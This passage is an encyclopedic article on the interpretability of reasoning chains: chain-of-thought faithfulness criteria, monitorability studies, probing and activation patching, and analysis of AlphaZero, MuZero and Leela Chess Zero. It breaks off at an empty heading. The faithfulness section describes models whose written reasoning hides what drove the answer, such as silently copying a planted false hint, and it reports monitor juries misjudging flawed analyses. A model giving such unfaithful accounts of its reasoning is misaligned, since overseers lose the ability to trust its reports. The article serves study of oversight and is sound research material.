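# Interpretability of reasoning chains in learned and search-based AI systems

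## Reasoning chains and what it means to recover and check them

A reasoning chain is the sequence of intermediate steps, written down or not, that leads a system from a question to its answer. The study of these chains in artificial intelligence is part of interpretability, which tries to establish what a trained system has learned and why it behaves as it does.

Researchers look for reasoning chains in four places. The first is the chain of thought, the working that a language model (a program that produces text by predicting what comes next) can write out before it answers. The second is the search tree that a game-playing program builds when it compares moves by trying them out, with branches for the continuations it examined. The third is the formal proof that a theorem prover produces, in a language strict enough for another program to check every line. The fourth is inside a neural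 network, a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units whose settings come from training. The network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, on the way to its output, and some of them may hold intermediate results. The first three are traces, or records that the system leaves behind. Activations disappear when the run ends unless an investigator saves them, and they are unlabeled.

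For any record of a system's reasoning, an investigator needs to find out whether the intermediate steps can be recovered, whether they are valid, meaning that each follows by the rules of the task, and whether they produced the answer. A good result on one question settles little about the others. For example, a proof that passes its checker is valid whatever process found it, and a page of algebra can be correct line by line even if it played no part in the model's choice of answer.

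The last question hardly arose for some older systems. MYCIN, an expert system that Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s, identified bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics by applying several hundred hand-written if-then rules. When the program requested a laboratory result, the doctor could type "why" to see the rule that needed it. After the program reached a conclusion, the doctor could type "how" to see the rules that had led there. The printout left out the medical grounds for a rule, but it was faithful to the program's own steps almost by construction, because it showed the rules the program had executed. Learned systems lack that property. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, so a trained network contains no list of rules to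 print.

### Four criteria for a faithful explanation

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated chain correctly describes the causes of the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that also surveys how 1,000 other papers treat chains of thought, defines a faithful explanation as a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation. Such an explanation may omit most of the detail, but it must correctly identify the factors that mattered and the relations between them. The paper divides this requirement into four criteria. The school problem of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm illustrates all four. The usual solution finds the hypotenuse from 5² + 12² = 169, whose square root is 13, and adds 5 + 12 + 13 to get 30 cm.

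A single reasoning step is causally irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. For example, a model might write that the hypotenuse is 16, then two lines later add "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides and answer 30. The line giving 16 did not contribute to that total.

Causal dependence concerns whether the conclusion depends on the reasoning. Barez and colleagues imagine a prompt that also contains a false hint, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model correctly uses Pythagoras' theorem to get 13 cm, then copies the hint's total into its last step and answers 32 without mentioning the hint. The correct steps before that don't explain why the model answered 32.

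A chain is complete if it includes all the critical causes. Both of these solutions are incomplete. One omits the hint, and the other omits whatever supplied the correct 13 after the model had written 16, perhaps a memory of the 5-12-13 triangle. A complete chain need not describe every internal operation, since no readable account could.

Soundness means that the steps meet the standards of correct reasoning in the field, such as logic or law. The square root of 169 is not 16, so the first solution is unsound as well.

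Applying the criteria takes some judgement. Barez and colleagues hold that the slip with the 16 does not necessarily break causal dependence, because working out a hypotenuse, even wrongly, still provides scaffolding for the solution. Their treatment of soundness is harder to accept. They write that it is "not a strict requirement", because a model can reason incorrectly, but then list it among four conditions that are "jointly necessary". If a model really does miscalculate the hypotenuse as 16, writes 16, adds 5 + 12 + 16 and answers 33, its chain is a truthful account of a bad calculation, which is what a person needs to find the mistake. Calling it unfaithful would confuse whether the steps are right with whether the model took them.

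One objection is that faithfulness is too high a standard, since people also give tidy reasons for decisions they made on other grounds. Barez and colleagues reply that in critical fields others can check a person's account against documents and other direct evidence, whereas users often accept a chain of thought unchecked. They add that investigators may examine a model's internals in ways that law and morality forbid with a person. This reply justifies wanting faithful explanations, but an unfaithful one can still be useful. If a model copied a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justified it from textbook medicine, a doctor could still use the textbook argument to check the diagnosis.

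### Legibility, validity and monitorability

The textbook argument in that example is valid but not faithful. The same is true of the triangle problem if a model recalls the answer 30 from memory and then writes out a derivation using Pythagoras' theorem. Each step follows logically, but the model did not use the steps to get the answer.

Legibility is a weaker property than either. A trace is legible if a person can read and follow it. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade chains of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility. Confused reasoning or a wrong path does not lower the grade as long as a reader can follow it. A separate grade, coverage, measures whether the text contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the same output. A chain in a language the user cannot read may score nothing for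 legibility but full marks for coverage. The five reasoning models they tested scored between 97% and 99.9% for legibility on difficult benchmarks, counting only questions that the models had answered correctly. Emmons and colleagues do not offer these figures as evidence of faithfulness. They think nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to compare the text with it.

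Monitorability is how well an observer can predict a chosen property of a model's behaviour from what it observes. It depends on the observer as much as on the trace. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) show how much monitorability can differ from faithfulness. They had the model DeepSeek-14B examine pieces of code for security flaws and asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade its analyses. The jury saw the code, the chain of thought, the answer and a reference answer. On 59 held-out cases its exact accuracy was 0.42, lower than the 0.53 from marking every analysis correct. In one case the jury accepted DeepSeek-14B's claim that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory. The claim is wrong because the function that measures the string and those that copy it all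 stop at the same null character. A jury can make this mistake whether or not the chain of thought reflects the model's computation.

Li and colleagues also found the reverse when they added an authority's hint to factual questions. A monitor correctly separated the answers that had changed from those that had not, while seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. However, a rule that looked only at the final answer did as well as the monitor, which makes the monitor's success less impressive.

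### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

To ask what produced an answer, one has to know what happens inside the model between reading and writing. A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, a layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text; in the triangle problem it could bring the 5 and the 12 together at the position where the model needs both. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running total, the residual stream. Barez and colleagues, in their survey of interpretability methods, write the computation of layer $\ell$ as

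$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the activations in the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The sum matters to investigators because it lets them treat the final state as a pile of separate contributions and ask what each one did.

A forward pass is one run of the text through all the model's layers. It produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts the next pass.

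Within a forward pass, each layer can use results only from earlier layers. Steps that depend on one another must therefore run in successive layers, so the number of layers limits how many of these steps a pass can perform. It limits the total amount of computation much less, because a single layer can run many independent calculations in parallel. The model can get around the limit on sequential steps by writing a token. The token becomes input to the next pass, where the first layer can build on a result that took the whole previous pass to compute.

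Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on this. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation that a system can carry out between two points an observer can read, such as two tokens. To measure it they break a network down into elementary operations on at most two numbers each and count along the longest path. Adding four numbers then takes two steps: two pairs first, and afterwards the two sums. A toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output comes to 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, they calculate an upper bound of

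$$4370 + 8\log_2 T$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the text adds only eight steps. At the maximum text length the bound is 4,490, and for the much larger Gemma 3 27B it is 11,662. These are ceilings, and they count single arithmetic operations, many of which may go into one step of reasoning as a person would describe it. (Networks that loop through the same layers need a different count.)

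Theoretical results support this. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) cite proofs that a transformer of constant depth cannot solve problems that need more serial steps as the input grows, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a large network. With a chain of thought, the effective depth grows with the length of the text, and such problems become solvable. The proofs rest on widely held but unproven assumptions about computation. They also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't give the input size at which any particular model would fail.

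Sufficiently long serial reasoning in a standard transformer must therefore pass through the text. Short chains need not, and the argument does not guarantee that a person can read the text. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) count a token as a readable point because the model was first trained to predict human text, and they still do so when later training has made the chain of thought illegible. Some tokens carry no reasoning step. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment by Pfau and colleagues in which models solved complex problems after producing rows of dots instead of a written argument. Pan and colleagues attribute the gain to added depth, which seems doubtful because a dot that is the same every time brings no result back to the first layer. The extra positions more likely let the models do more computation in parallel.

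### Reading activations with probes

When the reasoning steps stay inside the forward pass, the simplest tool for finding them is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one chosen fact from a network's activations. Researchers run the network on many inputs for which they know the fact, save the activations at one layer, train the classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. A linear probe, the simplest kind, compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold.

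A probe that succeeds on new inputs shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. For example, while a model works on the triangle, a probe could probably detect from its activations that the question is in English, even though the perimeter would be 30 in any language. A powerful probe can also compute information that the network has not. Given activations that contain only the 5 and the 12, a large enough classifier could learn to calculate 13, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the network had found the hypotenuse. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) quotes a warning from earlier work that a complex probe may infer features that the network never uses.

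Li and colleagues encountered a third problem in their security study. They fed DeepSeek-14B's own reasoning back into it and trained probes on its activations, averaged over the first 256 reasoning tokens, to detect whether the text contained certain steps, such as tracing how data flows through the program. The probes reached an AUC of 0.84 to 0.98. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) But a classifier given only the words did about as well, so the probes may have detected nothing more than what the model had just read.

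Li and colleagues then took the direction in activation space that the probe for "identifies a vulnerability" had learned, and replaced each activation's component along it with an average value. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they did the same along random directions. This is evidence that the direction plays a causal role, which the probe alone could not show, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.051 for the changed verdicts).

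### Changing activations by patching

Activation patching is a more controlled intervention. Investigators copy activations from one run of a model into another and see whether the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three forward passes. The clean run uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the investigators save the model's activations. The corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in". The patched run uses the Colosseum prompt again, but the investigators replace the activation at one chosen component with the one saved from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carried information that matters for the answer.

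Some invented numbers show how to score the result. Say the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.59 in the patched run. The patch has recovered 0.49 of a possible 0.70:

$$\frac{0.59 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 0.70$$

The patch restores 70% of the difference, a score of 0.7. A score of 0 would mean that the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 that it fully restored the clean result. Patching somewhere else might restore much of the same difference, so the 70% is not the component's share of the effect.

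Researchers often apply this ratio to logits instead of probabilities. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, does this. Zhang and Nanda recommend using the difference between the logits of two rival answers, here "Paris" and "Rome". Probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and shrinks them elsewhere. If "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers, the patched run above scores 71% by logits, almost the same as by probability. A weaker patch that raises "Paris" only to 0.30 scores 29% by probability and 38% by logits.

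The direction of the copy determines what a patch tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the originals were necessary for it. The method of corrupting the prompt also affects the result. When Zhang and Nanda added random noise to the subject of a sentence instead of swapping in another subject, the peak effect in the language model GPT-2 XL was two to five times as high. They suspect that noise puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, and they recommend swapping subjects instead. A patch that changes nothing is ambiguous, because networks often have redundant routes to the same answer, and a second route can take over when an investigator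 disables the first.

For a reasoning chain, the most informative patches target one intermediate result. In the triangle example, a second prompt could give legs of 9 and 12, making the hypotenuse 15 and the perimeter 36. An investigator who believes that certain activations hold the hypotenuse can copy them from the 5-12-13 run into the new one. If the model answers 34, which is 9 + 12 + 13, it has used the copied 13 as the hypotenuse. If it answers 30, the patch has carried over the final total, and the investigator has not found the intermediate step.

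## The search tree of AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, given only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion conventional chess program, without losing. Its reasoning combines a search, which produces a tree that anyone can inspect, with a neural network, whose judgements guide the search but which leaves no such record.

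The network takes a position and computes a prior, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value, which estimates the game's outcome between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses both. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, these outputs control the breadth and depth of the tree, because the search can neglect moves with a tiny prior and need not play every line to the end. The words "Monte Carlo" remain from older versions, which judged a position by playing random games from it.

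### How one simulation works

The tree starts as a single node, the position on the board, and each simulation normally adds one more. In the selection step, the program starts at this root and picks moves until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. Expansion adds that position as a node, and evaluation runs the network on it to get a prior and a value. Backup then carries the value back along the path to the root, adding one to the visit count of each move on the path and updating the average of all the values found below that move. The sign of the value flips at every other level because the players alternate turns and have opposite goals.

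Silver and colleagues describe the selection rule in words: it favours moves with a low visit count, a high prior and a high average value. The formula comes from an earlier program, AlphaGo Zero. At each position the search picks the move $a$ with the largest

$$Q(a) + c \cdot P(a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1 + N(a)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the average value found below move $a$, $P(a)$ is the move's prior, and $N(a)$ is its visit count. $N_{\text{total}}$ is the total number of visits to all moves from this position, and the constant $c$ sets how much weight exploration gets relative to the average value.

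In an example position with $c = 1.5$ and 33 visits so far, move A has a prior of 0.6, 30 visits and an average value of 0.50. Move B has a prior of 0.1 and 3 visits, but an average value of 0.55.

$$\text{A: } 0.50 + 1.5 \times 0.6 \times \frac{\sqrt{33}}{31} \approx 0.67 \qquad \text{B: } 0.55 + 1.5 \times 0.1 \times \frac{\sqrt{33}}{4} \approx 0.77$$

The search explores B next. If the new position below B gets a value of 0.15, B's average drops to (3 × 0.55 + 0.15)/4 = 0.45 and its score to about 0.62. A's score is still 0.67, so the following simulation goes back to A.

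In a match, AlphaZero finishes its simulations and plays the move with the most visits at the root. In training, where it used 800 simulations per move, it picks a move at random in proportion to the visits, for variety. If the search above had stopped at 33 visits, AlphaZero would have played A in a match because A had 30 visits and B had 3. B had the higher average value, so it would be wrong to explain the choice by saying that A had the best value.

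Training also moves the network's prior toward the search's visit counts. The prior therefore comes to include conclusions that once took 800 simulations to reach, and no tree records how the program first reached them.

### What the stored tree records

An investigator can recover from a saved tree which lines the program examined, how often it examined them, and what value it gave them. The lines contain only legal chess moves, because AlphaZero uses the rules to work out each position, and it scores finished games exactly. Every other value is an estimate, so a tree seldom proves that a move is best. The tree is a much better record of causes than a chain of thought, because the visit counts at the root determine the move, and an investigator can test whether a branch mattered by deleting it and running the search again.

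The tree does not record why the network gave a prior of 0.6 to move A. The network computed that number through 20 layers with 16,384 activations each. The prior matters more in some positions than in others, because search can overrule a bad one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design. They collected chess puzzles on which the network's own first choice was wrong, although its earlier layers had favoured the right move, and ran the search that Leela uses in training. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the right move. In those positions, the tree contains the reasoning that produced the answer. In a quiet position, where the search confirms the prior, most of the explanation lies in the network.

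The tree's size is a more practical obstacle. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. At the one minute per move allowed in their match, AlphaZero could still evaluate nearly five million positions for a single decision. Players and programmers therefore rely on the principal variation, the line of play in which both sides choose the moves that the search rates best. In AlphaZero's tree, this line follows the most visited move from each position.

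The principal variation explains less in AlphaZero than in a conventional engine. Stockfish uses minimax, which assumes that each side picks its best option, so the score at the root is the score of the position at the end of the principal variation. AlphaZero averages its evaluations of all the positions it searched below a move. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network because the network's errors tend to cancel, whereas minimax carries the largest error to the root. But averaging also means that no single line accounts for the value of a move, and positions near the end of the principal variation may have been visited only a few times.

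### Explaining a tree to people

Some researchers have built tools that answer questions from the tree's statistics. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (2025) describes a proof of concept for Ludii, a system with a large collection of games. The program prints messages beside the board, comparing the chosen move with the other moves available in the same position. It also uses common refinements of Monte Carlo tree search. One of these detects endgames whose result the search has proved, so the program can report a certain win instead of a promising average. Each added refinement changes how the search behaves, which makes consistent, readable messages harder to write.

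*Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (2024) starts from the user's question. Its planner chooses routes for paratransit, a door-to-door service for people who cannot use ordinary public transport. The method expresses the question in computation tree logic, a formal language for claims about branching futures, such as "on every branch the passenger arrives on time". It then checks the options in the search tree against the formula, collects the violations and fills in a template. In a user study, participants used a questionnaire to rate the quality of explanations for five routing scenarios, with two other methods for comparison. Such ratings measure whether an explanation seems clear and useful, but not whether it helps a reader predict the planner's next choice or notice a mistake.

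Chess allows a stricter test. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which club-level players solved puzzles with the important pieces highlighted. Their accuracy and speed differed significantly depending on which method chose the highlights. The highlights did not come from a search tree, but the same measure would work for explanations that do.

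Templates limit what a user can ask. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) replaces them with a language model, which accepts any question and finds the relevant part of the saved tree. If that part contains too little evidence, the framework expands the tree further from there. The language model then writes an answer from the visit counts, values and alternatives.

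Growing the search tree after AlphaZero has chosen a move makes a tool's answers more informative, but they may no longer explain the choice. Suppose a user asks why AlphaZero did not play a move C that received no visits. From the stored tree, the tool can answer only that C's prior was too low for the search to reach it. New simulations might reveal that C loses a rook. That is a valid reason to reject C, but it played no part in the decision, so presenting it as AlphaZero's reason would be unfaithful. The tool should mark which branches existed when AlphaZero chose its move.

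### Human chess concepts in the network

None of these tools explains the evaluations themselves. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022; preprint 2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues studied the network without the search. They asked whether its activations contain concepts that human players use, even though it was trained without human games.

A concept here is anything a program can compute from a position. The simplest are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a player still has both bishops, and others are scores, such as how freely the pieces can move. The researchers took the components of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and added 116 concepts of their own. Using positions from 100,000 human games, they trained sparse linear probes, which are limited to a small part of the activations, on up to 100,000 positions per concept and tested the probes on up to 30,000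 more. They repeated this for every layer and for versions of the network saved over a million training steps, which showed where in the network a concept becomes readable and when in training it first appears.

Probes for concepts with a numerical score are evaluated by $r^2$, the share of the score's variation between positions that the probe accounts for. A perfect probe gets 1, and always guessing the average gets 0. Once the network had trained for 64,000 steps, probes for Stockfish's total score exceeded 0.75 from the tenth layer on. Many concepts began to emerge at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave similar results. Probes on the raw board and on an untrained network did poorly for many of these concepts, so the trained network must make the information easier to read.

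McGrath and colleagues found that Stockfish's measure of threats was easiest to read at an early layer of the network and much harder to read later on. They infer that the network computes threats, uses them, and then either discards them or stores them in a form that a linear probe cannot read. They also found that it became steadily easier to read at deeper layers whether the opponent threatens mate in one, which they take as a sign of at least one move of look-ahead within a single forward pass.

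The researchers also examined the positions where the probe's predicted Stockfish score was furthest from the true one. In all 12 where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore half-finished exchanges because its search plays them out before evaluating the position. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture.

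The preprint also tries to predict the network's value output from the concepts, which comes closest to explaining an evaluation. Early in training, the number and worth of the pieces dominated the prediction, while king safety and mobility became important only later. This analysis shows which concepts correlate with the value across many positions, but it cannot establish why the network gave one position a value of 0.50.

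McGrath and colleagues state that their evidence is correlational. A probe may have found something that only accompanies a concept, and it is difficult to change one concept without changing others. For example, if a queen is pinned against its king, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Probes also missed some concepts, most often ones about pawns. The network may still represent these concepts, because a probe restricted to a few activations does badly when the information is spread over many squares.

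### New concepts and four grandmasters

Probing for known concepts cannot find anything that chess players have not already named. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for new ones, and used the search tree to do it. They took the line that AlphaZero preferred and compared it with worse lines from the same tree, on the assumption that some concept explains the preference. They represent the concept as a direction $v$ in the network's activations and solve

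$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t \le T$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations at step $t$ of the preferred and the worse line, and $T$ is the length of the lines. The direction must score the preferred line at least as high at every step. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute sizes of its entries, pushes most of them to zero. For plans whose point is to prevent something, the inequality is the other way round.

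This produces many candidates, most of them useless. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports how the researchers filtered them. They trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplify a concept and checked whether it then chose the final version's move in other such positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could account for them as well as activations from AlphaZero's games could, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

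Schut and colleagues also tested whether the network uses such directions. When they strengthened a direction in the activations, the network solved more puzzles on the matching theme. They ran this test on known strategic themes, however, so it supports the method more than any particular new concept.

Four of the world's strongest grandmasters took part in the human test: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and main lines of calculation, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The players' scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%.

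The study was small. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per test for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, which would make the gains five, three, two and one puzzles. No comparison group took the second test without the lesson, and the researchers acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty. The lesson failed to teach at least one concept, since a player who had found AlphaZero's move beforehand missed it in a later puzzle. However, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the last round and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they had learned. The journal version says that the results "suggest" an improvement, and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

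The grandmasters learned from excerpts of the search tree and never saw the direction $v$. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5, inviting Black to attack it with the pawn move h6, and only then retreated it to e3. The grandmaster had moved it to e3 immediately. In one critical continuation, White gives up the queen. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is exposed and White stands better, but without it White is lost. Comparing the two branches gives chess players a reason for provoking h6 that they can reuse. This reason is a human interpretation of the lines, and nobody has shown that the network valued them differently because of that pawn.

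### MuZero's imagined positions

Each node in AlphaZero's tree is a real game position. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, searches without a simulator of the game. One part of its network turns the current board or video-game screen into a list of numbers, called a latent state. Another part, the dynamics network, takes a latent state and a move and computes the next latent state. The search otherwise runs much as it does in AlphaZero, and the saved tree has the usual visit counts and values, but its nodes are latent states, which no one can set up on a board.

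MuZero's training does not require its latent state to describe a board. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets MuZero as learning a model that only has to give the right rewards and values. Two positions that differ only in an irrelevant pawn could therefore share a latent state without harming MuZero's play.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) added a component to MuZero's training that reconstructs the observation, meaning the board or screen, from the latent state, to show what the imagined positions contain. It covers 9×9 Go, the five-in-a-row game Gomoku and three Atari video games. Latent states were better in the board games than in the Atari games, and the dynamics network generally became less accurate the further ahead it simulated. Some loss is expected because each step builds on the last. If a model had an independent 2% chance of a serious error at every step, 90%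 of its lines would be free of serious errors after five steps, but only 67% after twenty.

MuZero plays well despite this because, according to the study, planning corrects the model's errors. A move's value averages over many imagined positions, so one bad position has a limited effect. The choice of move can therefore be sound even though an individual line that a person reads in the tree may pass through positions that could never arise.

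The decoded program also differed slightly from the original MuZero, because its training rewarded latent states that can be turned back into observations. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) had tried a similar addition, which left MuZero's performance about the same but made its model more faithful to the environment. Without the addition, there were signs of compounding errors. An unmodified MuZero may therefore play as well as the decoded one but predict positions less accurately.

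*What model does MuZero learn?* (Jinke He and colleagues, 2023) found that MuZero's model generalised poorly when used to evaluate ways of playing that were not part of its training. The search suffers less than this suggests, because the prior steers it towards moves for which the model is more accurate. But the search tree is still a poor guide to why MuZero rejected an unusual move, because the branch for that move will have few visits and its values come from the least reliable part of the model.

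## Look-ahead inside a chess network that does no search

Leela Chess Zero normally picks its moves with a tree search like AlphaZero's, but it can also play without one. It then runs a single forward pass and plays the move to which its network gives the highest probability. This leaves no tree to inspect, so any calculation of what will happen two moves later takes place in the network's activations.

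In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether a Leela chess network uses look-ahead, which means computing a present move from representations of later moves. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and it treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token. It calculates a move's score only from the final activations on the source square, where the piece stands, and the target square, where it lands. The researchers started from the guess that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

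### Why strong play does not settle the question

A slightly smaller Leela network, playing without search on the chess site Lichess, reached ratings over 2600, far above most amateurs. Human players at that level calculate variations, but a network might do as well by recognising patterns. For example, it can learn to favour a knight that attacks two pieces at once, which is often well placed, without working out the opponent's reply. Leela's training fits both explanations. The developers trained this network to reproduce the results of an earlier version's searches, which rewards the right move however the network finds it.

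Unfamiliar positions look like a better test of look-ahead, because memorised patterns should fail there. Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, provides many such positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that a different search-free transformer, rated 2750 at standard chess, drops close to amateur level in Chess960. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a model that follows the rules in very unusual positions but only partly adapts its strategy. Against players on Lichess, however, it was nearly as good at Chess960 as at standard chess. Neither result settles whether these networks look ahead, because a network that does may misjudge the unfamiliar positions it reaches, and a large stock of general patterns may carry over to new positions.

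### Choosing and altering the positions

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line for both sides. They count each player's turn as one move, so the solver plays the first and third moves and the opponent plays the second. To remove easy puzzles, they discarded those in which a much weaker Leela network gave any of the solver's moves more than 10% probability. Of the rest, they kept only those in which the full network gave every solver move at least 50% and the weak network gave the opponent's first reply at least 50%. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

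Jenner and colleagues explain in the published version that they kept only puzzles the network solved because their methods check for one particular line of play. When the network fails, it may be representing any of many wrong continuations, whereas there is only one correct continuation to check for.

The 2.5% of puzzles that remain after filtering contain an unusual number of sacrifices. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the solver has just moved to, compared with 47% before filtering. The study can therefore establish that look-ahead occurs in hard tactical positions, but not how much of Leela's ordinary play depends on it.

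In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. Anyone who stopped calculating after Black's reply would think White had lost a knight for nothing.

For each puzzle, the researchers generated a few hundred altered boards by adding or removing one pawn or by moving one other piece. They chose one that cut the full network's probability for the winning move to below 10% while hardly affecting the weak network. In the example, the altered square is h6. A piece there would block the rook's attack along the edge of the board, so White would give up the knight for nothing. A network that relied on simple features of the position should be mostly unaffected by such a change.

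### Patching the squares of future moves

The researchers used these pairs of boards for activation patching, copying activations from the run on the altered board into the run on the original, one square and one layer at a time.

The effect of patching is measured in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the right first move. In the knight puzzle, patching h6 has the largest effect in an early layer, h4 in the middle layers and g6 near the end. The effects at h6 and g6 are unsurprising, because the boards differ at h6 and the network's chosen move lands on g6. The effect at h4 is more surprising, because h4 is only the target of the rook's later move.

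The same pattern holds over the whole set. At layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average. For a move that started at 50%, this means

$$\ln\frac{0.50}{0.50} - 1.88 = -1.88 \approx \ln\frac{0.13}{0.87}$$

so its probability falls to 13%. As a comparison, the researchers took the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the first move's target. The average drop there was 0.55, which would take a move from 50% to 37%.

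This result shows where important information is, but not what the network does with it. A network that had memorised that a knight sacrifice on g6 works when a rook can reach the h-file would also need information about h4. The square of the second move had no comparable effect, which is odd because calculating a line involves the opponent's reply. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply does not make the first move any worse.

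### Attention heads that link present and future moves

If look-ahead determines the first move, information about the third move has to travel from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. Only attention moves information between squares. Each layer has 24 attention heads working in parallel, and each head has 4,096 entries that set how much information every square draws from every other.

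When the researchers patched one head at a time, L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest entry was the one that carries information from the third move's target to the first move's target, or from h4 to g6 in the example. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting that single entry to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero had much less effect.

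A single one of the network's about 1.5 million attention entries can have a strikingly large effect, though the drop was smaller in most puzzles. The effect also depends on the kind of puzzle. When the opponent's reply went to a different square from the first move, zeroing the other 4,095 entries in the same attention head did more damage than zeroing the one.

Other heads seem to compute the consequences of future moves. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, 27 that follow a bishop and 29 that follow a rook. If the third move is a rook move to h4, the rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares that a rook there would attack. To test this, the researchers blocked information flowing out of the third move's target square in the heads for the piece that would land there. They left the link back to the piece's current square intact,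 so the network could still represent the move but not its consequences. They used only puzzles whose best line continues after the third move, and in 60% of these the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

This is better evidence of look-ahead than patching alone because it involves a specific step in the calculation. The heads follow a particular piece's moves, and blocking them has an effect at a square the piece has not yet reached.

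### The probe for the third move

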